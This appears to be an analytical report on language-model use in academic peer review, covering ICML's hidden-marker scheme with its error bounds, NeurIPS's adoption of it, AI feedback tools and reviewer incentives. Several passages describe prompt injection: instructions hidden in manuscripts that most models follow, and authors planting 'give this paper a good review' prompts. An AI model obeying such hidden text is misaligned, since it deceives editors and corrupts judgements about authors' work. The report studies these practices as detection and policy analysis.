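The organisers draw each paper's marker at random from a list of phrases. If the list has 1,000 phrases and an honest review happens to contain three of them, the chance that one of the three is the paper's marker is 3 in 1,000. This holds whatever the reviewer's style, because the reviewer never saw the marker.

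At a large conference, a test that wrongly flags one honest review in 1,000 would flag about 53 in a collection of 53,000. Rao and colleagues therefore limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole collection. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

family-wise error rate ≤ appearances of candidate markers in honest reviews / number of candidate markers

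The top line counts each candidate once for every review that contains it. The limit holds even if the reviews resemble one another, so it avoids the assumption of independent errors that makes many calculations about reviewers unreliable.

Rao and colleagues tested three kinds of marker on 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, which predates ChatGPT, after mixing in 100 model-written reviews that contained a marker. One kind was a rare technical term chosen from a list of 1,000. Honest reviews contained an average of 4.6 terms from the list, about 45,700 in total, so a simple search for one term would wrongly flag about 46 reviews. Another kind was an invented citation, made from a random surname and year, with 109,989 possibilities. Honest reviews contained only about 320 citations from that set, so the chance of any false flag is at most 0.3%.

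When too many candidate markers appear in a collection of reviews by chance, the method excludes the reviews and candidates responsible until it meets the chosen limit. If the list of candidates is short, it has to exclude so much that it detects almost nothing.

| Marker | Possible versions | Share of model-written reviews that included it | Marked reviews caught, with the family-wise error rate held to 1% |
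|---|---|---|---|
| Rare technical term | 1,000 | 45% to 95%, depending on the model | 0% |
| Set opening phrase | 1,200 | 80% to 96% | 6% |
| Invented citation | 109,989 | 95% to 100% | 100% |

ICML's version has far more possibilities because its marker is a pair of phrases. A dictionary of 170,000 phrases yields about 14.4 billion pairs (170,000 × 169,999 / 2). Agarwal and colleagues give a family-wise error rate of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, for all the reviews under the ban, but not the working. The inequality shows how such a figure can arise. A review that happens to contain m dictionary phrases contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so one with eight phrases contains 28. If all of the roughly 53,000 reviews were like that, the limit would be

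53,000 × 28 / 14.4 billion ≈ 0.0001

The eight phrases are a reconstruction, but even with 16 phrases per review, the limit would be below 1 in 2,000.

This calculation shows that coincidence can't explain hundreds of matches. It can't exclude a mistake in how the organisers drew or recorded the phrases, or a reviewer who copied them from the hidden instruction, which is why the check by a person matters.

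### What ICML found and whom it punished

The search flagged 795 reviews from 506 reviewers, about 1.5% of all reviews under the ban. The organisers deleted these reviews. Markers appeared in more than half of the reviews by 51 of these reviewers, and the organisers deleted all their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool.

The heaviest penalty was desk rejection, which the organisers applied to 497 submissions, about 2% of the total. These submissions had named 398 of the 506 reviewers as their reciprocal reviewers. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so they lost no papers this way. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, and area chairs for other papers had to look for replacement reviewers.

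ICML also marked the papers under its permissive policy. Kim and colleagues report that the same search flagged about 2.9% of roughly 34,000 reviews under that policy, or nearly 1,000. The organisers took no action, because these reviewers were allowed to give the manuscript to a private model. As a side effect, a reviewer who followed the rules could end up with two planted phrases in their review.

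The rate under the permissive policy was about twice as high, but many reviewers had chosen their policy, so the comparison doesn't show how much the ban itself reduced this kind of use.

### Many more reviewers used models than the markers caught

In the anonymous survey that followed the review process, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 1.5%, which is a share of reviews, not reviewers. About 63% of ICML's 17,886 reviewers, or some 11,300 people, worked under the ban, and the markers caught 506 of them, about 4.5%.

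The survey left out the reviewers ICML had caught, so the 22.5% who reported breaking the ban are additional violators. If those who answered were typical, around 2,400 reviewers broke the ban without being caught, and the markers exposed about one violator in six. Few reviewers responded, so the true fraction could be quite different. The gap is even wider under the permissive policy, where 91.5% of reviewers said they had used a model but the search flagged only 2.9% of reviews.

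Agarwal and colleagues say the method is easy to get round and may catch only the most careless cases, in which someone gives the PDF to a model and pastes the answer into the review form. In their own trials shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. If reviewers' models did the same, the 795 matches would correspond to somewhat fewer than 1,000 such reviews, or nearly 2% of those under the ban. Most of the other uses that reviewers reported, such as asking a model to explain the paper, would leave nothing for the search to find. The 1.5% is therefore a minimum, probably a very low one, and a poor measure of how common model use is.

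Markers may also become less effective. They work because models follow instructions hidden in a document, and developers have good reason to fix this weakness because attackers also exploit it. Several respondents to the survey praised ICML's markers but called them "already obsolete". An area chair can infer almost nothing about how a reviewer worked from a review that lacks the phrases.

### What a match shows

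If both phrases appear in a review and the reviewer wasn't quoting the instruction, a model almost certainly read that manuscript file and some of its output ended up in the review. This is the evidence needed to enforce a confidentiality rule such as PLOS's or Elsevier's, and it also shows a breach of a complete ban such as ICML's conservative policy.

But a match can't show whose criticisms the review contains. One reviewer might write the whole review, then give a model the draft and the paper and ask for better English. Another might ask a model for a complete review and submit it unread. Both reviews could contain the same two phrases. Only the second reviewer would have broken the permissive policy, so ICML could not have punished reviewers under that policy on this evidence alone. Text detectors have the same problem with polished reviews.

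Hidden markers are better than detectors at protecting reviewers who use a model only to polish their own text. These reviewers don't give the model the manuscript, which contains the marker, but detectors still wrongly flag some of them.

A match is also not evidence that a review is bad, and Agarwal and colleagues say they did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews or anyone's intentions. A reviewer who left two planted phrases in a review was not necessarily careless. Rao and colleagues recommend markers that people are unlikely to notice, so even a reviewer who reread the text might have missed them.

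### NeurIPS adopts the method

NeurIPS also hid markers in the papers it sent out for review in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Nihar Shah, who helped develop the method and was ICML's scientific integrity chair, shared it with the NeurIPS team. The phrases included "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper".

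Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, told The Transmitter that she had found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own paper. If "the same prompt" means the same phrases, the guarantee behind ICML's 1 in 10,000 figure would not carry over. That guarantee depends on drawing a different marker for each paper from a huge list, and a human reviewer could easily write "the claims of the paper". The NeurIPS committee declined to discuss details because that would make the markers less effective, so outsiders cannot tell whether a match at NeurIPS is as strong evidence as one at ICML.

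Both cases involve machine-learning conferences. Rao and colleagues also tested the method on 52 grant proposals to the US National Science Foundation, and GPT-4o included the invented citation in 89% of its reviews, so markers could probably work for funders and journals too. But a journal editor handles far fewer reports at a time and can more easily ask a reviewer directly.

### Is it fair to deceive reviewers?

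Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover who reviewed for NeurIPS, objects that a trap which "presumes bad faith" damages the trust that reviewing depends on. The ICML organisers say that reviewers break trust when they ignore a rule they have agreed to, and that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban. One aim of ICML's *LLM Policy* is to respect authors who don't want models to read their papers, and without some form of enforcement those authors would have to rely on reviewers' word alone.

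The organisers have the stronger argument about the marker itself, since it doesn't tempt anyone to upload a paper and has no effect on a reviewer who never does. The secrecy is harder to defend. The section of NeurIPS's handbook on reviewers' use of models doesn't mention that the organisers hide instructions in the papers. The statistical guarantee doesn't depend on keeping the method secret, since reviewers can know that markers exist without knowing the phrases. Announcing the markers would reduce the number of people caught, but perhaps by less than organisers fear. ICML's markers were public knowledge for almost the entire reviewing period, and the search still flagged 795 reviews.

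Shah, who helped devise and run the scheme, says that researchers expressed "overwhelming support" for the markers and that many were tired of colleagues who pasted in generated reviews. He is not a neutral judge of the scheme's popularity, but several respondents to ICML's anonymous survey also praised it.

### Authors can pay for a hidden instruction they didn't write

Secrecy can also hurt authors, because some of them hide instructions of their own. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (November 2026) reported that such prompts had appeared in published papers. NeurIPS forbids authors to hide such prompts, so a reviewer who finds hidden text has good reason to suspect them. Auer at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the prompt. He changed his mind only when he found hidden prompts in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing them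 online. He thinks other papers may have suffered in the same way.

The NeurIPS committee says it has replied to every reviewer who reported the prompts and told them not to penalise the paper. That doesn't help authors whose reviewer drew the wrong conclusion and never wrote in. A sentence in the reviewer instructions would protect them.

A blind reviewer whose software reads the file aloud might hear an instruction that sighted colleagues can't see, and mistake it for part of the paper or for misconduct by the authors. The ICML post doesn't discuss this problem. A venue could offer an unmarked copy to anyone who needs one, but it would then have to take that reviewer's word that they hadn't used a language model.

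### Should co-authors lose their paper?

When ICML rejected 497 papers, it also punished people who had done nothing wrong. A rejected paper might be a doctoral student's main work of the year, and the student had no way to check how a co-author reviewed confidential manuscripts.

The organisers can reply that they gave notice, since ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that people who break the rules may have their submissions rejected. Authors also named their own reciprocal reviewer, so a team whose reviewer broke the rules arguably hasn't kept its side of the exchange. This justifies some penalty for the paper, but it is a weak reason to reject it regardless of its merits.

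The penalty was also blunt, because a reciprocal reviewer lost their submission whether one review was flagged or all of them were. ICML aimed for five or six papers per reviewer, and only 51 of the 506 flagged reviewers had matches in more than half of their reviews. A match doesn't show whether a model polished a review or wrote all of it, so the organisers couldn't fit the punishment to the offence. ACL Rolling Review can bar reviewers who use generated reviews from submitting papers in the next cycle, which at least spares papers already under review.

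Heavy penalties might also drive reviewers away from the strict policy. Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use* quotes a critic who predicts that the rejections will "only demotivate all the reviewers", who will then avoid any policy that bans AI. If they did, authors who want a review without models would find it harder to get one, because a conference can offer the strict policy only if enough reviewers will work under it.

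## What can tools built into the review process do that detection cannot?

Venues can build tools into their review process that comment on reviews, check papers, or record how reviewers use a model. These tools can improve a review without anyone having to prove who wrote it. Text detectors and hidden markers help organisers find out how a reviewer worked, but they don't show whether the review is sound, and a careless review does the same damage even if a person wrote every word.

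### Suggestions for reviewers at ICLR 2025

In autumn 2024, thousands of ICLR reviewers received suggestions on reviews they had just submitted. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which used five copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two copies separately compared the review with the paper and looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. A third merged their suggestions, a fourth removed mistakes and nitpicking, and a fifth formatted the result. Only the reviewer and the program chairs saw the suggestions, and the reviewer could ignore them. Each review cost about 50 cents to process.

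The system posted suggestions only if they passed four automatic tests, which checked that they were constructive, were addressed to the reviewer, did more than repeat the review, and had the right format. The tests did not check whether a suggestion was true, which was left to the fourth model. To avoid false claims, the researchers allowed the system to point out a misunderstanding only if it could quote the passage that the reviewer had missed. As a result, it rarely did so, and most suggestions asked reviewers to be more specific. The tool therefore mainly helped reviewers express their criticisms more clearly, and did little to establish whether those criticisms were right.

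The researchers randomly selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews. Of these, 18,946 received suggestions, while the others either needed none or had suggestions that failed the tests. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received suggestions and 9.4% of those in the control group. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the 26.6% figure leaves out selected reviews that received no suggestions. But even if none of those had been revised, the rate across all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so the suggestions prompted many revisions.

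It is harder to say how much the reviews improved. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. However, all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of their suggestions. Revised reviews also grew by 80 words on average, and length alone can raise ratings. Across all selected reviews, length increased by only 14 words more than in the control group. Authors' replies were 6% longer, which may mean they had clearer points to answer. Papers with at least one selected review had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, against 30.8% for the rest, a difference that chance could explain.

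One exchange shows what such a tool can and can't do. A reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of open-weight models, and the tool pointed to a table with results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. The new question was more precise, and the authors no longer had to point out the table. But a reviewer who wanted to keep objecting could have asked the same question.

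Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 of the reviewers and interviewed nine. Of those surveyed, 56.9% said they had revised their review, about twice the rate in the full experiment, so the volunteers were probably unusually engaged. Even so, they rated the suggestions as only slightly relevant (4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7), and their rating for constructiveness (3.9) was no different from neutral. Experienced reviewers were less likely to make changes.

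Several interviewees found the suggestions generic and received them when they already considered the job finished. One had asked the authors for an extra experiment and explained why, and the tool suggested also asking them why they hadn't run it. Interviewees would have preferred help with harder tasks, such as tracing earlier work or understanding the benchmarks in an unfamiliar subfield. A tool of this kind seems most useful for improving the vaguest reviews, at little cost and with little risk to decisions.

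### Checking a paper before anyone reviews it

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) checks the manuscript instead, while the authors can still change it. Google first offered it in November 2025 to authors submitting to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* (Woodruff) promised them that the programme committee would never see the reports. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that authors had opted in for more than 80% of submitted papers by the end of the trial. In January 2026 ICML offered a broader version on the same terms, and PAT processed about 4,500 papers in under two weeks.

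Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, explain why they didn't just ask a model to review a paper many times. Suppose each run lists ten possible problems and has a 10% chance of finding the serious one. Ten runs leave the author with about 100 problems to check, and if the runs are independent, there is a 35% chance that all ten missed the serious one (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

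PAT instead divides the work among several models. One model splits the paper into segments, such as the theory or the experiments, and assigns more computation to the harder ones. Other models each check one segment, with access to the full paper. A final model merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to catch references to papers or theorems that don't exist.

The team tested PAT on 26 mathematics and computer-science papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs, which had led to corrections or retractions. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors, and PAT, running on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). In one paper on Banach spaces, the single request failed to catch a false claim that PAT refuted with a counterexample. With so few errors, PAT's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 96%. The errors were also public, so the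 model might have seen them in training or PAT might have found them on the web. Jayaram and colleagues describe no check for either, and they don't report how many false alarms PAT raised on these papers.

The surveys give some idea of false alarms.

| Author survey, from Google's paper | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
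| Found a gap in the theory that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of the feedback | not reported | 31% |

More than a third of the authors did not find the feedback mostly factual, yet nearly all would use PAT again. This makes sense because an author can dismiss a false claim about their own proof in a minute and may save months by fixing a real bug. A reviewer with the same report would need much longer to tell false claims from real bugs, and could repeat a false claim in the review.

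Google's researchers built the tool and ran the surveys, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to reply. The published figures also differ. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, report 869 responses, of which 73.3% called the feedback very or mostly helpful, while Google's paper gives 90.7% of 733. Neither account explains the gap. According to the retrospective, the 35.4% covers only authors whose papers contained theory, and the 31% only those with experimental results. Neither trial had a control group, so nobody knows whether PAT reduced the number of errors in the papers that reached reviewers.

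A tool for authors can make the reviewer's job harder. Jayaram and colleagues warn that removing obvious mistakes may make weak papers look stronger than they are. PAT is less useful for gaming a review, because it gives no score to optimise and ran only once per manuscript in these trials. Other tools are designed to make false alarms easier to dismiss. *PaperDoctor* (2026), for example, links each finding to an exact place in the paper and separates errors from warnings that a person should check.

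### An assistant that keeps a record

In a three-way experiment at NeurIPS 2026, reviewers work unaided or with one of two versions of the conference's own assistant. If a reviewer using the assistant writes that a baseline is missing, the assistant's log should show whether the reviewer or the model raised this first, which detectors and markers can't determine. The log also shows which of the model's criticisms the reviewer rejected, which can't be learned from the finished review.

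Since NeurIPS assigns the condition separately for each paper, the researchers can compare a person's assisted reviews with the same person's unaided ones. Generous or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use a model, and this comparison removes most of that bias. It could still understate the assistant's effect, because a reviewer may pick up a useful question from the model and later ask it in an unaided review. The reviewers are also volunteers who know that the organisers are recording them. As of early December 2026, no results seem to be public.

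### A journal that runs its own AI review

In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Hemant Bhargava and colleagues propose a workflow for journals in which every submission first receives an AI review designed by the journal. This review covers only tasks the journal has tested, such as checking for missing information or inconsistencies, and makes no recommendation. The submitting authors may withdraw the paper or write a short response, but may not revise the manuscript at this stage. Human reviewers then receive the paper, the AI review and the response. This lets authors correct a model's mistake before it influences a reviewer, whereas they normally never see the output when a reviewer uses a chatbot privately.

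The danger is that all the reviewers now read the same AI review. Bhargava and colleagues treat each reviewer's estimate of a paper's quality as a mix of their own judgement and the AI's. If reviewers give the AI review a weight w, the variance of the error in the panel's average is

w² × (error variance of the AI review) + (1 − w)² × (error variance of one reviewer) / (number of reviewers)

Adding reviewers shrinks the second term but not the first. In the article's illustration, the AI review is noisier than a typical reviewer, with an error variance of 2. Three unaided reviewers each have a variance of 1.43. If two reviewers share the same total time, each can read more carefully, and each reviewer's variance falls to 1.20. The first two rows below are from the article, and the other two apply its formula to different panels.

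| Panel, with the same total reviewing time | Weight on the AI review | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, no AI review | none | 0.476 |
| Two reviewers who see the AI review | 20% | 0.463 |
| Two reviewers who see the AI review | 50% | 0.650 |
| Three reviewers who see the AI review | 20% | 0.385 |

Bhargava and colleagues use the second row to argue that even a mediocre AI review can let a journal manage with fewer reviewers. But the gain is small, and with these numbers, two reviewers with the AI review do better than three without it only if they give it a weight between about 15% and 31%. Nobody knows what weight real reviewers would give it. Keeping the third reviewer improves accuracy much more, so the case for dropping one depends on how hard reviewers are to find.

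The formula also assumes that the AI review is right on average and that its errors are unrelated to the reviewers' own. Neither assumption is safe, because some models recommend rejection far too often and reviewers may privately consult a similar model. The article contains no trial data, but it suggests that a journal could collect some by withholding the AI review from a randomly chosen group of reviewers and comparing their reports with the others', especially on papers that seem novel.

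In *Structured AI Integration as Quality Control for Peer Review*, Turner, Swiatecka-Urban and Krishnan (2026) also propose using models to check the human reviews. A model could flag a score that doesn't match the comments, hostile language, or pressure to cite the reviewer's own work. People would still judge novelty and feasibility. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that such tools could give an overcommitted reviewer an excuse not to read the paper properly.

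### Testing a tool before relying on it

ICLR's team refined its prompts on 50 poor reviews from the previous year until the system gave good suggestions for all of them. This is a sensible way to build a tool but a weak test of it, because the prompts were adjusted to fit those reviews. Baumann and colleagues call for rigorous evaluation before any venue automates reviewing. A venue could already assemble a reasonable certificate from existing methods.

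A test of such a tool would start with planted errors in papers the developers have never seen, mixed with clean copies so that false alarms count against the tool. Unlike the public errors in Google's test, planted errors can't be found by searching the web for a published correction. *Beyond Imitation* shows how to grade them by seriousness. Rachel Teo and her colleagues had a model map the claims and evidence in each of 257 conference papers, then planted a total of 1,164 contradictions at different distances from the main claim. The systems they tested found fewer of the contradictions further from the main claim. A venue could therefore set a high pass mark for errors that undermine the main claim and a lower one for errors in details.

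The venue would then run the tool several times on the same papers and compare the criticisms as well as any scores. If a serious objection appears in only three runs out of ten, it is mostly luck whether an author has to answer it. To test for bias, the venue could change only the authors' university or the confidence of the wording, as researchers have done with reviewing models, and see whether the tool's findings change.

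Finally, the venue would publish the exact model version, settings and test results, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changed the model. If it also published the prompt, authors could tune their papers to it. Bhargava and colleagues lean towards keeping both the tool and its prompt from authors before submission. A reasonable compromise is to publish the model version and test results at the start, and the prompt after the decisions.

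Passing these tests wouldn't show that a tool checks the right things. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Jessica Hullman (2026) separates checks for basic integrity, such as fake citations, from the much more contentious checks for supposed signs of good science, such as preregistration (publishing a research plan before collecting data). Once a journal's tool rewards preregistration, authors have a reason to do less exploratory work, even if the tool only informs human reviewers. Hullman thinks any check can be gamed. She wants developers to state how they assume the signal each check looks for relates to research quality, so that a field can debate those assumptions.

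### Who checks the checker?

Models also mark most of these tests, and they make mistakes. In *Beyond Imitation*, OpenAI's o3 decided whether each review had identified the planted contradiction. On unmodified papers, where the right answer was always no, it was correct 99.9% of the time. When a review had found the contradiction, o3 recognised this in only 86.8% of cases. A reviewing system with a measured detection rate of 60% might therefore have found about 69% of the contradictions (0.60 / 0.868). People who rated 50 of the planted contradictions found that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the sentences around them, which may have made them easier to spot than natural errors.

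Adding another model to check the one doing the marking only moves the problem, so at some point people have to read a sample. If experts check 100 randomly chosen findings and none is false, the true rate of false findings is probably below 3%. AAAI could have done this for its AI reviews at modest cost. The checkers should also not work for the supplier. In Google's test of PAT, a model did the marking and one of the researchers audited every mark, which is more careful than most such tests but not independent.

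### Would reviewers avoid an assistant that records them?

A log is useful only if reviewers use the tool that keeps it. A reviewer who needs a basic concept explained may not want the organisers to see the question, and can ask ChatGPT instead. The venue would then lose the record and its control over where the manuscript goes. No study has measured how common this is, but the rule-breaking at ICML suggests that some reviewers would do it.

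How much reviewers mind logging may depend on who can read the log. NeurIPS replaces all names with random strings, which helps, but models can often identify reviewers from their writing, and a log contains much more of that writing than a review does. Opinions also differ on what a venue should disclose. One reviewer whom Chen and colleagues interviewed said that AI use would be more acceptable if the conference supplied the tool and showed how much it had contributed to each review.

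If a venue uses the logs to punish reviewers, it will probably get fewer honest logs. Venues could instead withhold the logs from area chairs and anyone who decides on penalties, and publish only totals. Reviewers could still release their own log if someone accused them of submitting a generated review. That would give honest reviewers a reason to use the venue's assistant, since organisers can't verify how someone used a private chatbot.

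## Which incentives would bring back careful reading?

Logging a reviewer's use of an AI assistant shows how they worked, but doesn't give them a reason to work harder. Reading a paper closely takes hours. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that 88% of reviewers in that field spend more than two hours on a single journal paper. Generating a review takes minutes, and area chairs rarely notice the difference or reward the extra work.

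Hakobyan (2026), in *Buying the Right to Monitor*, turns this choice into a formal model. Leaving out a fixed cost that both options share, the reviewer's payoffs are

careful review: reward − cost of careful reading

generated review: γ × (1 − p) × reward − p × penalty

The reward is whatever the reviewer gains by seeming to have done the job well, such as an editor's good opinion. γ is how convincing a generated review looks, from 0 to 1, and p is the chance that the editor detects it. The reviewer reads carefully only if

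cost of careful reading < reward × (1 − γ × (1 − p)) + p × penalty

Suppose that seeming diligent is worth two hours of the reviewer's time, a generated review is 90% as convincing as a careful one (γ = 0.9), and nobody checks. The right-hand side is then 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 hours, so the reviewer reads carefully only if it takes less than 12 minutes. Doubling the reward raises this limit to 24 minutes. Catching half of all generated reviews, with the original reward, raises it to 1.1 hours, even with no penalty. As models improve and γ approaches 1, rewards have almost no effect unless someone can tell the two kinds of review apart.

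Reviewers can also decline an invitation. When models write poor reviews, people who don't want to do the work decline. Once generated reviews are convincing enough to make accepting worthwhile, the same people accept and submit one. In Hakobyan's main example, this happens when γ reaches 0.32, and the share of reviewers who read the paper drops from all to one in eight. The numbers are illustrative, but an editor who counted only accepted invitations would think the shortage of reviewers had eased.

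Hakobyan treats generated reviews as pure noise, which underestimates the models of 2026. But a venue can get a model's opinion of a paper for under a dollar, so it gains little from a reviewer who passes one off as their own.

The proposed reforms change different parts of the inequality.

| Reform | Main effect | What it changes for the reviewer | How it could increase hidden model use |
|---|---|---|---|
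| Compulsory reviewing by authors | More reviewers | Removes the option to decline | People who would have declined generate a review |
| Penalties on the reviewer's own papers | More effort, where a breach is easy to prove | Penalty | A generated review avoids penalties for lateness |
| Ratings by authors | More effort, if authors can tell | Chance of detection | Authors may rate generated reviews highly |
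| Badges, points and pay | More reviewers; more effort only if someone checks quality | Reward | Each generated review earns the reward too |
| Submission caps and fees | Fewer submissions | Cost of careful reading, through a lighter load | Little direct risk |
| Publishing or signing reviews | Possibly more effort, but fewer willing reviewers | Chance of detection, damage to reputation | Reviewers may use a model to disguise their style |
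| Showing how one reached a judgement | More effort, if someone checks | Chance of detection | A model can write the explanation too |

### Making authors review

In 2026, ICLR required every author of three or more papers to review at least six. Each submission also needed at least one qualified author who had registered to review three papers. The 2027 rules are similar. *Governance Outruns Analysis* (Xing and Brian, 2026) applied them to the previous year's 19,814 submissions and found that the required reviews would cover 84.2% of the 75,859 that the conference needed, if everyone did the minimum.

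The reviewing burden is uneven. A paper had on average 3.8 reviews and 5.7 authors, so each author's share was about 0.67 reviews per paper. Someone who registers for a single paper and writes three reviews does about 4.5 times their share, while someone with 20 papers who writes six does less than half. About 81% of authors have no reviewing duty. Even so, authors with three or more papers would together write some 24,000 more reviews than their share, because only those with nine or more papers write fewer than theirs. Xing and Brian suggest making the duty proportional to the number of papers, which would cover all the reviews needed.

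Compulsory reviewing increases the supply of reviewers, but it can't ensure that anyone reads the papers. People who would otherwise have declined now have to choose between careful work and a generated review, and many of them will be those who find careful work most burdensome. Zhong (2026), in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, calls requiring all authors to review "a slow-acting poison" for this reason. Many authors contributed only a specialised component and are poorly placed to judge a general paper. AAAI told its 2026 reviewers to "do your best" with papers outside their field. Wang and colleagues similarly object that obligation may increase the number of reviewers but cannot create scarce expertise.

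The little evidence on how authors behave when they are required to review concerns their scores. *ICLR 2025 Townhall*, a forum account of the conference's town hall by root, reports that these authors gave marginally lower scores than other reviewers, and that the difference mostly disappeared in the final decisions. This suggests that authors don't do much damage by marking down their competitors, but average scores don't show whether reviewers read the papers. Since July 2025, ACL Rolling Review has let authors ask for an exemption from reviewing if they lack the expertise. A venue that wants careful reviews should probably do the same, and let people who lack the time postpone their duty.

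### Penalties that reach the reviewer's own papers

Reviewers who don't care about reviewing usually care about their own submissions. At CVPR 2025, area chairs identified reviewers who had abandoned their duties or submitted extremely poor reviews, and the conference rejected 19 of those reviewers' papers that it might otherwise have accepted. ICML extended the threat in 2026, when its program chairs warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) that a reviewer or area chair who failed in their duties could lose all their papers.

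ICML's hidden markers caught hundreds of reviewers, even though the method was no secret. Losing a paper as a penalty is far worse than spending a few more hours on a review, so even a small chance of detection should deter people. But deterrence depends on how likely reviewers think detection is, and many probably believed that nobody would check.

Zhong argues that rejection is too harsh for ordinary bad reviewing, so venues reserve it for flagrant cases. A reviewer who writes "needs more experiments" on every paper runs almost no risk of it. Late and missing reviews are the easiest breaches to prove, and a reviewer who is short of time can avoid both in minutes with a language model. If a conference punishes lateness more reliably than carelessness, it gives hurried reviewers a reason to generate their reviews.

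Rejecting all of an author's papers when they fail to finish their reviews also concentrates the risk. Suppose a reviewer with five papers has a 2% chance of failing to finish. The expected loss is 0.1 papers, the same as if each paper faced a separate 2% risk, but here all five are rejected together. Xing and Brian found 899 submissions that depended on a single qualified author who had at least three papers. The other authors couldn't see whether that person was finishing the reviews, and couldn't replace them after the deadline. *Which Coauthor Should I Nominate in My 99 ICLR Submissions?* (2025) analyses how to reduce the risk of rejection under ICLR's 2026 rule, which rejects a paper if its nominated reviewer behaves irresponsibly. The conference wants teams to nominate their most reliable member, but a small team may have only one candidate.

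Milder penalties avoid much of this. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the conference allowed chairs to withhold the reviews of an author's papers if the author's own reviews were late. It reserved rejection for gross negligence and gave reviewers a chance to fix a review that an area chair had flagged. Xing and Brian propose treating unfinished reviews as a debt that reduces how many papers the author can submit next time. ICLR removes reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flag for poor reviews (ICLR, 2026). Removal protects later authors but hardly punishes someone who reviewed only because the rules required it.

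### Letting authors rate reviews

Authors know their own paper and could notice a careless review more easily than an area chair with a dozen papers. Their ratings are hard to trust, though, because authors like reviews that recommend acceptance. A study of NeurIPS 2022 confirmed this bias. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, propose to get round it by releasing each review in two parts:

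1. The authors receive the summary, the strengths and the reviewer's questions. They rate whether the reviewer understood the paper and whether the questions show careful reading.
2. The conference then releases the weaknesses and the score, and the authors can no longer change their ratings.

Area chairs would see each reviewer's average rating across several papers, so one resentful author could do little harm. The conference would also use a language model to generate its own review and show it only to the authors, who could flag human reviews that resembled it. Jaeho Kim, one of the proposers, argues in AIhub's *ICML2025 outstanding position paper interview with Jaeho Kim* (2025) that authors can quickly spot a reviewer who hasn't engaged with their paper.

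The proposal to have authors rate reviews was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. A model can easily write an accurate summary and sensible questions, and authors in the AAAI pilot preferred the model's reviews to human ones on most criteria. If authors rate only the first half of a review, a generated review could outscore an honest one by a tired expert, and the reviewer who submitted it would earn a badge. The proposers expect some people to refuse to review if authors will rate them, and others to write more generously to please authors. They want to cap the length of the first half, since padding raises ratings. A conference could test the scheme by including some model-written reviews and checking whether authors rate them lower than careful human ones.

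### Badges and points

Many conferences already honour good reviewers. In 2026, ICML offered free registration to the top 25%. Kim, Lee and Lee also propose adding badges for the top 10% and 30% to researchers' public profiles, and scoring reviewers by the later impact of the papers they reviewed. That score seems a poor measure of care, because a reviewer could score highly just by being assigned a paper that became famous.

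Zhong proposes a currency that researchers earn by reviewing and can spend at several conferences. An ordinary review might earn one point, an emergency review two, and an award for outstanding reviewing three more. Researchers could spend five points to skip a review duty, 50 to get an extra expert reviewer for a disputed paper, or 100 for free registration. Authors could also deposit ten points per submission, which they would lose if all the reviewers found the paper clearly unready. Deposits suit such papers because separate committees in the NeurIPS experiments agreed most about clearly weak submissions. Nobody could sell points or give them away. To discourage careless reviewing for points, Zhong would limit how many reviews count and deduct points when the other reviewers and the area chair agree that a review is unacceptable.

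The small deductions are the most useful part of the scheme because a mistaken one would do little harm, so area chairs could use them often. Points for completed reviews are riskier because reviewers can earn them with almost no effort by generating the reviews. Zhong concedes that the proposal has no experimental support and argues that conferences can't run controlled comparisons of their rules. But ICML randomised its policies on language models in the same year, so a conference could presumably offer points to a random half of its reviewers.

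*Quorum*, a planned information-technology journal, would build a similar exchange into its rules. *Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (Ozer, 2026) describes a system in which each completed review earns one credit and each submission uses one. In Ozer's simulation, the community grew from 40 to about 330 members, submitted about 603 papers, and found a full panel for a paper in a median of seven days. But each paper needs three reviews and uses only one of its author's credits, so the journal depends on people who review more than they submit. They would build up credits they have no use for, and the simulation can't show how long real researchers would keep doing that.

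### Paying reviewers

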